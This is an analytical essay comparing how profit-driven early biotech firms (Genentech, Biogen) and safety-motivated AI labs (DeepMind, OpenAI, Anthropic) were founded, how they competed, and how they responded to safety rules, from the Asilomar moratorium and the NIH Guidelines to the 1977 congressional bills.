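# Safety-motivated AI labs and profit-driven biotech firms: founding purpose, competition and openness to governance

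## Recombinant DNA firms and frontier AI labs: the comparison and its terms

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources, usually copying it inside a host cell such as a bacterium. Two early companies, Genentech (1976) and Biogen (1978), set out to turn the technique into products. A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as DeepMind (2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). In both fields, some of the people who developed the technology warned early that it might be dangerous. The biotechnology founders still started their companies for commercial reasons, while the AI founders gave catastrophic risk as one of their reasons for starting theirs. Catastrophic risk here means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or human extinction, or of permanent loss of human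 control.

Comparing the two groups can help show how much a founding commitment to safety affects a company's conduct once it has investors and rivals, and whether that commitment makes the company more or less willing to accept outside rules.

### What recombinant DNA is and why biologists feared it

A bacterium keeps most of its genes on a chromosome and a few on small loops of DNA called plasmids. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, described the standard experiment. The scientist removes a plasmid from the cell and cuts it open with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at particular points, then does the same to DNA from another organism, such as a fly, a frog or a person. Certain enzymes leave "sticky" ends that fit any other end cut by the same enzyme, which helps the pieces join. In the test tube, some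 of the loops close up again with a piece of the foreign DNA inside. The scientist puts the new loop back into a bacterium, and whenever the bacterium divides, each daughter cell gets a copy. The added DNA is less than a thousandth of the cell's total, so the cell is still essentially a bacterium. But if it can read the added gene, it will make the protein the gene codes for, and a vat of such bacteria can make a lot of that protein, which made human insulin an obvious candidate.

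The concern was the host bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut, where they swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Berg postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard of the plan at a summer course, telephoned him to object (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*).

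Two years later the worry spread well beyond one laboratory. At a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids, each of which gave bacteria resistance to a different antibiotic. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Part of the unease was that many biologists had little training in handling germs. Fredrickson describes laboratories where people still moved cultures by sucking them up a tube, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths.

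### The moratorium, Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered a small committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily on two types of experiment: making plasmids that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other self-replicating DNA. For work with animal DNA in general they asked only for care, and they conceded that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also called for an international meeting and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Nobody could enforce these requests. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,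 1973-1980*, scientists grumbled, some of them loudly, but everyone observed the moratorium.

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, with about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, and 16 journalists. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened it by excluding human genetic engineering and military uses from discussion, which left laboratory safety. On the last morning, a large majority voted that work should continue with safeguards. Only four or five people, including Cohen, voted against the final statement as a whole.

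The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk, starting strict and changing as evidence came in. It called for postponing a few experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous organisms and growing more than ten liters of bacteria that could make a harmful product. It also said that serious problems might arise later, when industry, medicine and agriculture used the technique on a large scale.

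The new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), met the day after Asilomar closed and adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own Guidelines. They were tougher: in the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* (1976), the agency noted that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed work under less strict conditions. For each kind of experiment the Guidelines prescribed one of four levels of physical containment:

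- **P1** is an ordinary microbiology laboratory, where people work on open benches and follow standard good practice.
- **P2** restricts who may enter during experiments and adds safety cabinets for procedures that throw a lot of fine droplets into the air.
- **P3** puts the entire laboratory under inward air flow, so that air leaks in and not out.
- **P4** confines experiments to airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through glove ports, in an isolated facility with air locks and a compulsory shower on the way out.

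A separate scale covered biological containment, the use of microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At its middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive an escape. An institutional biosafety committee at each university oversaw the work locally, under the RAC.

Fredrickson, who issued the rules as NIH director, stressed in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that they were guidelines and lacked the legal force of regulations. The NIH's leverage came from funding, since it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support. It had no such leverage over a company that took no federal funds, and as Talbot points out, the original Guidelines did not mention private industry.

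### Why companies lead in AI

A frontier AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behavior comes from billions of adjustable numbers rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. To train one, engineers run enormous quantities of text and other data through it for weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips, while an algorithm adjusts the numbers to improve its answers. The chips, electricity and staff for a leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Universities do not have that much money and research councils do not grant it, so it comes from investors and large technology companies that expect revenue. The revenue from one model helps pay for the next.

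Early gene splicing was cheap compared with frontier AI development. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Genentech received $100,000 of venture capital by mid-1976 and spent it on insulin work in Boyer's university laboratory. The public already funded the science, so a public agency could reach nearly all the relevant researchers by writing safety conditions into its grants. No agency has comparable influence over frontier AI labs. A government that wants to bind them has to pass a law, use its existing powers, or bargain, and the result in each case depends a good deal on how the company responds.

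### Which came first, the rules or the companies

In the usual account of the two industries, university scientists had discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA and drafted rules before the first gene-splicing firm had a product, while AI labs built frontier models before binding rules existed.

The account is right about biotechnology's products but somewhat oversimplifies the rest. Genentech's scientists announced their first cloned human hormone, somatostatin, in December 1977, about a year and a half after the Guidelines. But Yi shows that commercial interest began before the Guidelines. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after the named inventors, Cohen and Boyer, signed the call for a moratorium. Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the Guidelines came out.

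Company representatives also attended Asilomar, as Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder*. The list of participants that Fredrickson prints includes scientists from General Electric and the drug maker Searle. It also includes Boyer, as well as Phillip Sharp, Kenneth Murray and Charles Weissmann, who helped to found Biogen three years later.

So it is not quite accurate to say that disinterested scientists came first and business afterward. It still matters that a public agency had issued a detailed safety standard, after open hearings, before anyone had a product to defend, and that the standard applied to the university laboratories where the companies' founders worked. Berg came to think that timing mattered a great deal. In Berg (2004), *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, he observed that the scientists had settled the matter before any entrenched opposition formed, and doubted that the model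 would work for later controversies, partly because economic self-interest so often affects them.

In AI the order was reversed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Union's duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models began to apply only in August 2025. By then the leading labs had customers, large investors and staff whose job was to talk to governments. They had also begun to publish safety frameworks, which are policies they set for themselves on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they find them. There were attempts to hold an Asilomar for AI, including an invitation-only workshop at the same site, where the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, produced a set of principles in 2017. Technology leaders later called for a moratorium, which the Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*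 compares to the biologists' pause, but the leading AI labs kept training models.

### Two questions, and what would answer them

One question in comparing biotech firms and AI labs is whether they keep their founding purpose or drift from it. A founding purpose is the aim that founders stated publicly or wrote into legal documents when the organization began. Mission drift is a change in what the organization does, away from that purpose and toward what funders, customers or rivals reward.

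Openness to governance means how a company responds when outsiders try to constrain it: whether it discloses information, admits inspectors, follows voluntary rules, and supports or fights binding ones. A company faithful to a safety purpose may still resist regulation if its managers sincerely believe they are the careful ones and resent a rule that slows them but not a careless rival. A firm that cares only about profit may want regulation, because clear rules reassure customers and keep local governments from each writing their own.

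The strongest evidence of whether a company has kept its founding purpose is who can appoint or remove directors, block a sale or dismiss the chief executive, and whether they have ever used that power against the company's financial interest. Control rights that nobody has exercised are hard to assess. Specific commitments, such as a promise to spend a given share of resources on safety or to hold back a model that fails a test, are also useful evidence because one can check whether the company kept them, dropped them or quietly reworded them before a launch.

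A company shows how open it is to governance through what it discloses, above all results that embarrass it, and through its lobbying, where the amendments it seeks are better evidence than its public support for "regulation" in general. The best evidence is how it behaves when obeying a rule means a late product or a lost contract, because complying when little is at stake doesn't show much. Such episodes are rare, and outsiders often learn of them late or from one side only.

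One legal form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), bears on both questions. Directors oversee a company and hire and fire its chief executive. They must inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and put the company's interests above their own (the duty of loyalty). In an ordinary corporation in Delaware, where most large American companies register, those duties ultimately serve the shareholders' financial interest, though courts leave directors wide room for judgment. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Delaware's 2013 PBC law also requires directors to weigh the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, but it does not specify how much weight to give each consideration. Only shareholders above a minimum stake can sue if directors neglect the purpose. In practice, the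 form protects directors who want to put the purpose first but does rather little to make others do so.

### What five companies can show

Five companies are too few to measure an effect. A more serious problem is that all the safety-motivated companies are in AI and both profit-driven ones are in biotechnology, so any difference between the groups might come from purpose or from anything else that separates the two industries. The five are also famous companies that survived, so the comparison leaves out firms that failed because they kept to their purpose.

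A single well-documented case can still refute the claim that a founding purpose always lasts, or that it never does. Following one decision closely, by examining what each party wanted and who had the power to get it, can show how a purpose held or gave way. The three AI labs can be compared more fairly with one another than with Genentech, because they share a technology and a period but differ in ownership and legal form.

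Several differences between the two groups could make the comparison misleading. The most obvious is era, since the founders of Genentech and Biogen could not have chosen to form a public benefit corporation, which did not yet exist. Cost may matter more. A lab that needs billions of dollars has to keep its investors content in a way that a firm with $100,000 and a borrowed university bench does not, so if AI labs drift further from their founding purpose, the price of chips may explain it better than any weakness in their founders' convictions. The feared harms also differ in size. Biologists worried mainly about infections, cancers and possibly epidemics that might start in a laboratory, while some AI founders worry about human extinction. It is not obvious how that fear affects their openness to governance. People who believe the stakes are that high might accept almost any rule, or might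 conclude that they must stay ahead of less careful rivals whatever the rule says.

The harm feared from recombinant DNA mostly did not occur. Berg wrote that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments in thirty years without any documented hazard to public health. The NIH lowered its containment requirements in December 1978 and kept loosening them, so biotechnology firms faced the strictest rules only briefly and never had to face evidence that the risks were worse than they had thought. Nobody can yet say the same of the harm feared from AI. Fredrickson argued that anyone judging Asilomar should disregard the fact that the hazards never appeared, since the participants could not have known that. The same applies to judging a Genentech manager who was deciding in 1977 how seriously to take a P3 laboratory.

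## What the founders of each company set out to do

### Genentech

In January 1976 Robert Swanson, a 28-year-old venture capitalist, drove from Silicon Valley to see Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). He had asked for ten minutes (Dorey, 1999). Swanson had been looking for biology investments for Kleiner & Perkins and had followed Boyer's work with Stanley Cohen on gene splicing. Kleiner Perkins' *Pioneering medical breakthroughs with biotechnology* recounts that he pitched a company to both scientists. Boyer was enthusiastic, and he and Swanson shook hands on a deal over a beer. They incorporated Genentech in April with Swanson as chief executive, while Boyer kept his professorship.

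Boyer and Swanson each put in $500. According to MedCity News, that gave Boyer a third of the company, while Kleiner & Perkins paid $250,000 for an equal stake. Yi's history records only $100,000 arriving by mid-1976, so the larger figure may include later payments.

Genentech's *Our Founders* describes Swanson's proposal as a plan to "develop and market useful products" with recombinant DNA. In practice that meant human proteins that doctors already had reason to prescribe. Insulin was attractive because people with diabetes were already buying insulin that drug makers extracted from pig and cattle pancreases. Genentech also claims that nobody had yet recognized the technique's potential for new products, which is wrong. Sally Smith Hughes, a historian who interviewed many of the people involved, writes in the opening of her book on Genentech (excerpted by Barnes & Noble) that Cohen and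 Boyer designed the technique for basic research but "immediately foresaw its practical applications", including insulin. Swanson contributed money and a willingness to start at once.

Genentech's scientists and their collaborators made human insulin in bacteria in September 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly began selling it in 1982. Genentech's founders took the company public before then, in October 1980, offering about a million shares at $35 each. The price reached $88 within the first hour, and by the end of the day the stake Boyer had bought for $500 was worth tens of millions of dollars on paper.

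### Biogen and the label "profit-driven"

Established scientists dominated Biogen from the start. The biologists who founded it in Geneva in 1978 included Walter Gilbert of Harvard, Phillip Sharp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kenneth Murray of Edinburgh, Heinz Schaller of Heidelberg and Charles Weissmann of Zurich. The Immigrant Learning Center, which profiles immigrant entrepreneurs, credits Weissmann with persuading other prominent scientists to join. Much of the early money came from large industrial companies, especially Inco, a Canadian nickel producer, and Schering-Plough, an American drug maker.

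Those investors influenced what Biogen worked on, and medicine was one of several markets it pursued. According to an early news report reprinted by GEN (2011), Biogen's first American operations were to concentrate on industrial uses of DNA, mainly because of its corporate investors, who by then included the chemical company Monsanto. Robert Fildes, who ran the American business, said only that the plans for Monsanto involved industrial chemicals. He expected Biogen to be profitable by the mid-1980s.

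It was also the market where Biogen first succeeded. Weissmann's laboratory cloned the gene for alpha interferon, a protein that helps the immune system fight viruses. He told the Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, that this made it possible to produce the protein in any quantity. Schering-Plough eventually sold the drug in more than 60 countries, according to the company history *Biogen Inc*. In the early 1980s Gilbert gave up his Harvard chair to run Biogen as chief executive. He built a research network across several countries to look for new drugs, and the company spent tens of millions of dollars at least as fast as it raised them. This seems to be weak evidence that he cared about more than the return, since many people who care only about the return have lost money in the same way.

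"Profit-driven" accurately describes the companies' legal form and what their investors wanted, but it is too crude a label for the founding scientists. Looking back on his career in a talk that MedCity News covered, Boyer spoke of the pleasure of discovery: "It's nice to make an original observation. You own it." The same molecules also looked promising for both medicine and profit, so I would not infer much about anyone's priorities from the choice to work on them.

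Their colleagues were uneasy mostly about money. In UCSF's *Biotech's Birthplace* (2025), Michael Bishop, then on the faculty, calls it a "sea change" for an academic to be so closely involved with a company. Other academics soon followed, and in 1981 Boyer's colleague William Rutter co-founded the biotechnology firm Chiron.

The founders also knew about the hazards, since Boyer had signed the moratorium letter and three of Biogen's founders had been at Asilomar. Hughes's 1994 oral history interview with Mary Betlach of Boyer's laboratory, held at the Bancroft Library, covers both commercial applications and biosafety. But none of the founders seems to have given the hazards as a reason for starting a company, or argued that gene splicing would be safer if Genentech did it first. They treated safety as a condition that others were already setting for their work.

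### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any cognitive task a person can. Hassabis described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else.

Legg wrote more openly about the danger than the other founders. He completed his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008, and by 2009 he was warning publicly that a machine well above human level could design still more powerful ones. In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, he answered written questions about AI risk. He gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.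 He ranked AI as his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second.

Two of Legg's other answers help explain why someone with his views would start an AI company. Asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to build it, he called this a chicken and egg problem because nobody yet knew how a human-level system would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. He also said one sign that human-level AI was getting close would be a machine that could learn a wide range of games from raw perception and carry what it learned from one to another. His company, DeepMind, was deliberately working toward this milestone, which he had said would mean the danger was near. It made its name in 2013 with a program that learned to play several Atari video games from the pixels on the screen.

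Of the three AI labs, DeepMind has the weakest claim to having been founded for safety. Its stated aim was to build AI, and the clearest warnings about it came from one founder speaking for himself. DeepMind's early investors included Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. The company had no product on the market when Google bought it in 2014, in a deal that included a promise of an ethics board.

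### OpenAI

In 2015 Sam Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in early-stage startups. In two blog posts that February and March, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and argued that governments should regulate it. On May 25 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

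The message is one of dozens in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Some became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI published others in response, so the selection is hardly neutral. But the founders wrote these messages to one another years before the dispute.

Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers could earn as much as at a successful start-up. He added that they would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". In June he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also suggested delaying a planned public letter on regulation until the lab was under way, when he could present it as the thoughts of someone building the technology.

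The founders announced OpenAI on December 11, 2015, as a nonprofit research company that would advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without needing to make a profit. They warned that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it wrongly. Musk had insisted on announcing $1 billion of funding because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors did not. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), Musk ended up giving the nonprofit under $45 million, while other donors together gave over $90 million.

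In private, the founders often feared a specific rival. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad if a company with a "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes another line from the court documents, that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down".

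Their remedy was to spread the technology widely. In a draft answer to a *Wired* fact checker, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any one bad actor in check. This approach addresses the danger of a single owner, but it may make accidents and deliberate misuse more likely. In January 2016, a correspondent whose name the court redacted warned Musk that giving AI away could increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

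By 2017 OpenAI's founders also feared that one of their own might gain sole control of AGI. That July, Sutskever estimated that OpenAI needed to go from 600 specialized chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. Raising that much implied a for-profit company, and Musk wanted initial control of it. Sutskever and Brockman objected in an email that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and argued that since they had worried Hassabis might create one, it made no sense to build a structure that would let Musk do so. They also admitted that the prospect of financial return had been driving their own decisions, which was why they had not objected sooner. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* places this dispute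 over control at the center of the later lawsuit.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had led much of OpenAI's research, left in December 2020. He was one of seven former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, counts 14 other researchers who eventually followed him from OpenAI to Anthropic, including his sister Daniela.

Amodei's own explanation is that the group believed AI models would keep improving as developers trained them with more computing power, but that computing power alone would not give the models good values. He says they also trusted one another. Former employees put more weight on the founders' distrust of OpenAI's leaders. They told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders felt these leaders were not taking safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a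 powerful technology. Some added that Amodei and Altman had clashed personally. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes a May 2021 *Financial Times* report that traced the split to differences over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in 2019.

These accounts are compatible, since people can leave an employer for several reasons. Most come from the people who left or from unnamed sources, so they are better evidence of what the founders believed about OpenAI than of whether those beliefs were right.

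In 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn led the round. He co-founded Skype, gives heavily to work on AI risk, and had earlier invested in DeepMind. When Anthropic announced the funding, it said its goal was to do research that would let it build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploy them for people's benefit.

Two years later, Anthropic described the risks at length in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and that competition might push companies or nations to deploy systems they could not trust. The result could be catastrophic, either because the systems pursued dangerous goals or because they made innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. Anthropic conceded that almost everyone who had ever claimed to be working on one of history's biggest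 developments had been wrong, "often laughably so". Its legal purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

### The argument for building what one fears

It may seem strange to respond to a danger by building it. The reasoning is similar in Altman's emails and in Anthropic's essay, and it runs roughly as follows:

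1. Somebody will build very powerful AI fairly soon, whether or not any particular group of careful people takes part.
2. How badly it goes depends on who builds it and how.
3. Careful people can do more at a leading lab than outside one, because they can study the most capable models, shape the norms that rivals follow and advise governments with authority.
4. The founders are careful people, and they will stay careful once they have investors and competitors.
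5. The good that their care does will outweigh any harm from adding another lab to the race.

If all of this is true, careful people should start a lab.

Altman asserted that AI was coming anyway, while Anthropic gave evidence for it. Some of Anthropic's founders had worked on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, the data and computing power used to train it, and its performance. They had found that performance improved predictably with scale, and the computing power behind the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. The forecast of rapid progress has held up very well, but it isn't enough to support the argument. A group that cannot prevent a technology may still affect when it arrives, and a delay of a year or two could be valuable if safety researchers used the time. The belief that AI is coming anyway is also partly self-fulfilling, because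 each group that acts on it makes AI's arrival a little more likely.

Anthropic's case for working at the frontier is more detailed. It argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that researchers need to see how a method holds up as models grow, and that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, someone will have to demonstrate the danger on them. This argument develops Legg's point that one can't make a thing safe without knowing what it is, and I find no strong reply to it among the critics.

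However, it supports access to frontier models, which does not strictly require owning a company that makes them. A government could require labs to give outside researchers access, or labs could offer it voluntarily.

The founders' confidence in their own future conduct is much less well supported. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak complains that the essay doesn't discuss anyone's incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all face strong pressure to speed up. He thought that if Anthropic expected to resist that pressure, it needed to explain how.

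The history of the three labs gives another reason for doubt, because each new group of founders relied on the claim that careful people would stay careful but rejected it when judging the careful people before them. One of DeepMind's founders considered AI the century's greatest risk, yet OpenAI's founders saw DeepMind as the threat. OpenAI set out to be the responsible alternative, but within about five years some of its senior researchers had decided its leaders could not be trusted and left to start Anthropic. By November 2026 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was telling Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

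The most common objection is that every new lab is also a new competitor. The emails show OpenAI competing almost immediately. On the day it launched, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits "massive counteroffers", and he raised their pay in response. Two months later Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. In 2017 Sutskever's list of what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI included the best AI results every year and "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

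A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless lab gets to powerful AI first and 10% if a careful one does, and that a new careful lab would have a one in four chance of being first. Founding it lowers the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. But if the extra competition makes every lab hurry, and this adds three percentage points to the risk whichever lab is first, the overall risk becomes 20.5%, slightly higher than if the new lab had not been founded. Nobody knows the real figures, and quite small changes in them can determine whether founding the lab raises or lowers the risk.

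Selection can also favor overly optimistic founders, even when everyone acts in good faith. If ten groups each honestly but imperfectly estimate how much their own lab would help, those that go ahead will tend to be the ones that overestimated.

Anthropic responded to the objection in 2023 by acknowledging a "difficult trade-off" and writing that it must make every effort to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. As examples of restraint, it said that it generally did not publish research that made models more capable, and that after training the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Holding Claude back was a real sacrifice for a young company, though the delay lasted about a year. Anthropic also argued that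 if making AI safe proved close to impossible, its role would be to collect the evidence and warn others, which a lab without frontier models could not do as convincingly.

Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race", since it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. Anthropic has more recently argued that competition can improve safety. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that a careful lab can succeed commercially and by making safety something companies compete on.

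The argument gives a careful person a respectable reason to work on frontier models. It is a much weaker reason to start another company, because it then depends on the founders' judgment of their own character and their effect on rivals, and founders are badly placed to judge either.

### Whether talk of risk was marketing

On November 18, 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it raced to build AI that improves itself. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is. They include Max Tegmark, who has campaigned for years to slow AI down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement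 to speed it up. A few, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, have their own AI businesses.

People who make this charge may mean either that the founders never believed in the danger, or that they believed in it and also found it useful. The evidence for these two claims is very different.

The founders probably did not make the fear up. Legg gave his estimates in 2011, when the subject was more likely to hurt a researcher's reputation than help it. He told TIME that he used to bring up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, and that many found it "completely bonkers". Altman and Musk wrote to each other privately about the danger before they had a company to promote. A commenter on another copy of the *OpenAI Email Archives* adds that both had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the risk, and had met Bostrom. But we can't tell from the private messages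 whether the fear was disinterested. Musk most feared a competitor's victory, and a person in that position has a strong motive to believe that his own victory would be safer.

There is much better evidence that the founders used the fear, especially to recruit. Three days before OpenAI's launch, Musk told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In their draft, they said frankly that the pay was low compared with other offers and that the founders hoped the goal would matter more. Once the recruits had committed, Altman reported that they said DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. Sutskever defended publishing everything for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". In 2018 Brockman called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and proposed keeping it by staying a nonprofit if possible and putting more effort into safety.

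The emails give a rough idea of how much pay researchers would give up for the mission. OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year, plus a small share in Y Combinator's investments, and then raised their salaries to $275,000. One of them had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. But another candidate, who was earning $800,000 at Facebook, worried about taking such a large pay cut, and when Brockman asked Musk about pay, Musk replied, "Let's go higher." Two years later Brockman admitted that OpenAI was still losing people, almost always over pay.

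The evidence for Anthropic is more circumstantial. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, but sincere founders would have hired the same people. Its approach to investors also complicates the charge. The prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but a company selling shares has to disclose its risks anyway. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a writer who takes extinction risk seriously, found that the company mentioned that risk only briefly and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal business. For the share offering's website, Anthropic chose a passage on faster science, economic growth and cures for disease from its founders' letter.

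Anthropic does not seem to have frightened investors into buying its shares. That answers only part of the critics' complaint, since a company can benefit from a reputation for safety without dwelling on the disaster it hopes to avoid. The emails of OpenAI's founders show that they used a sincere belief to hire people they could not otherwise have afforded. But employees who accept less money for the sake of a purpose have a reason to object when it changes.

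### The five companies at founding

The table shows what each company's founders aimed to do and what they started with. The entries under "hazard" include only concerns that founders raised in connection with the company or its purpose.

| Company | Stated purpose | First money | First product | Hazard named at founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genentech (1976) | Develop and market useful products with recombinant DNA | $100,000 to $250,000 from Kleiner & Perkins; $500 from each founder | Human insulin, which Eli Lilly sold from 1982 | None, though Boyer had signed the 1974 moratorium letter |
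| Biogen (1978) | Develop drugs and industrial products with recombinant DNA | Corporate investment, chiefly from Inco and Schering-Plough | Alpha interferon, which Schering-Plough sold | None, though three founders had attended Asilomar |
| DeepMind (2010) | Build general AI and use it to solve other problems | Venture capital, including Founders Fund | None before Google bought it in 2014 | Human extinction from AI above human level, in Legg's personal statements |
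| OpenAI (2015) | Advance AI to benefit humanity as a whole, with no need for profit | Donations: under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from others | Paid access to its GPT-3 language model, from 2020 | Control of AI by one company or person; damage from AI that people build or use wrongly |
| Anthropic (2021) | Build more capable, general and reliable AI for people's benefit | $124 million, in a round that Tallinn led | Claude, from 2023 | Powerful AI that nobody can reliably control, and a careless race to deploy it (set out in full in 2023) |

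## How early biotechnology firms came under safety rules

The NIH Guidelines did not bind companies that paid for their own experiments. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy noticed this at once, and in July 1976 they urged President Gerald Ford to make sure that everyone doing the research followed the Guidelines. Ford set up a committee of federal agencies, which reviewed existing statutes and found that no combination of them clearly covered all the work, the Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). The workplace safety law, for example, dealt with recognized hazards and significant risks, while the dangers of gene splicing were still hypothetical. In 1977, according to Talbot, the committee then recommended a new law to extend the rules to private industry.

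### The bills of 1977

Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses. Some bills would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks, and others would have licensed laboratories. The mildest came from the NIH director's staff. Its main purpose was to replace local rules with temporary federal ones, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Committees approved two bills, Kennedy's in the Senate and one in the House, but neither reached the floor, according to Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

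The best-documented lobbying came from universities. By 1977 many biologists thought they had exaggerated the danger. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that June, experts agreed that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. That same month, 137 scientists at the Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Scientists at the same annual conference had raised the alarm four years earlier. In *Legislative the Laboratories*, Sullivan found it ironic that some of the people who had first warned about the research were now working hard to prevent the strictest controls.

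The campaign worked, at least for a while. The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), a hostile account, credited it with getting Kennedy to withdraw support from his own bill that October. The article also described junior faculty at Harvard who feared that objecting to senior colleagues' research would hurt their careers. One biologist, Ursula Goodenough, dropped out of the debate because of the pressure.

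Harvard wanted a federal law, provided that it overrode local ones. With two other universities it formed a group called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities and hired a lobbyist. Chira's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard dropped its support for a House bill when an amendment weakened the override clause. A committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Kennedy wanted towns to be free to set stricter rules than Washington's. Most of the controversy over the bills was about this point, and much less was about whether the rules should cover companies.

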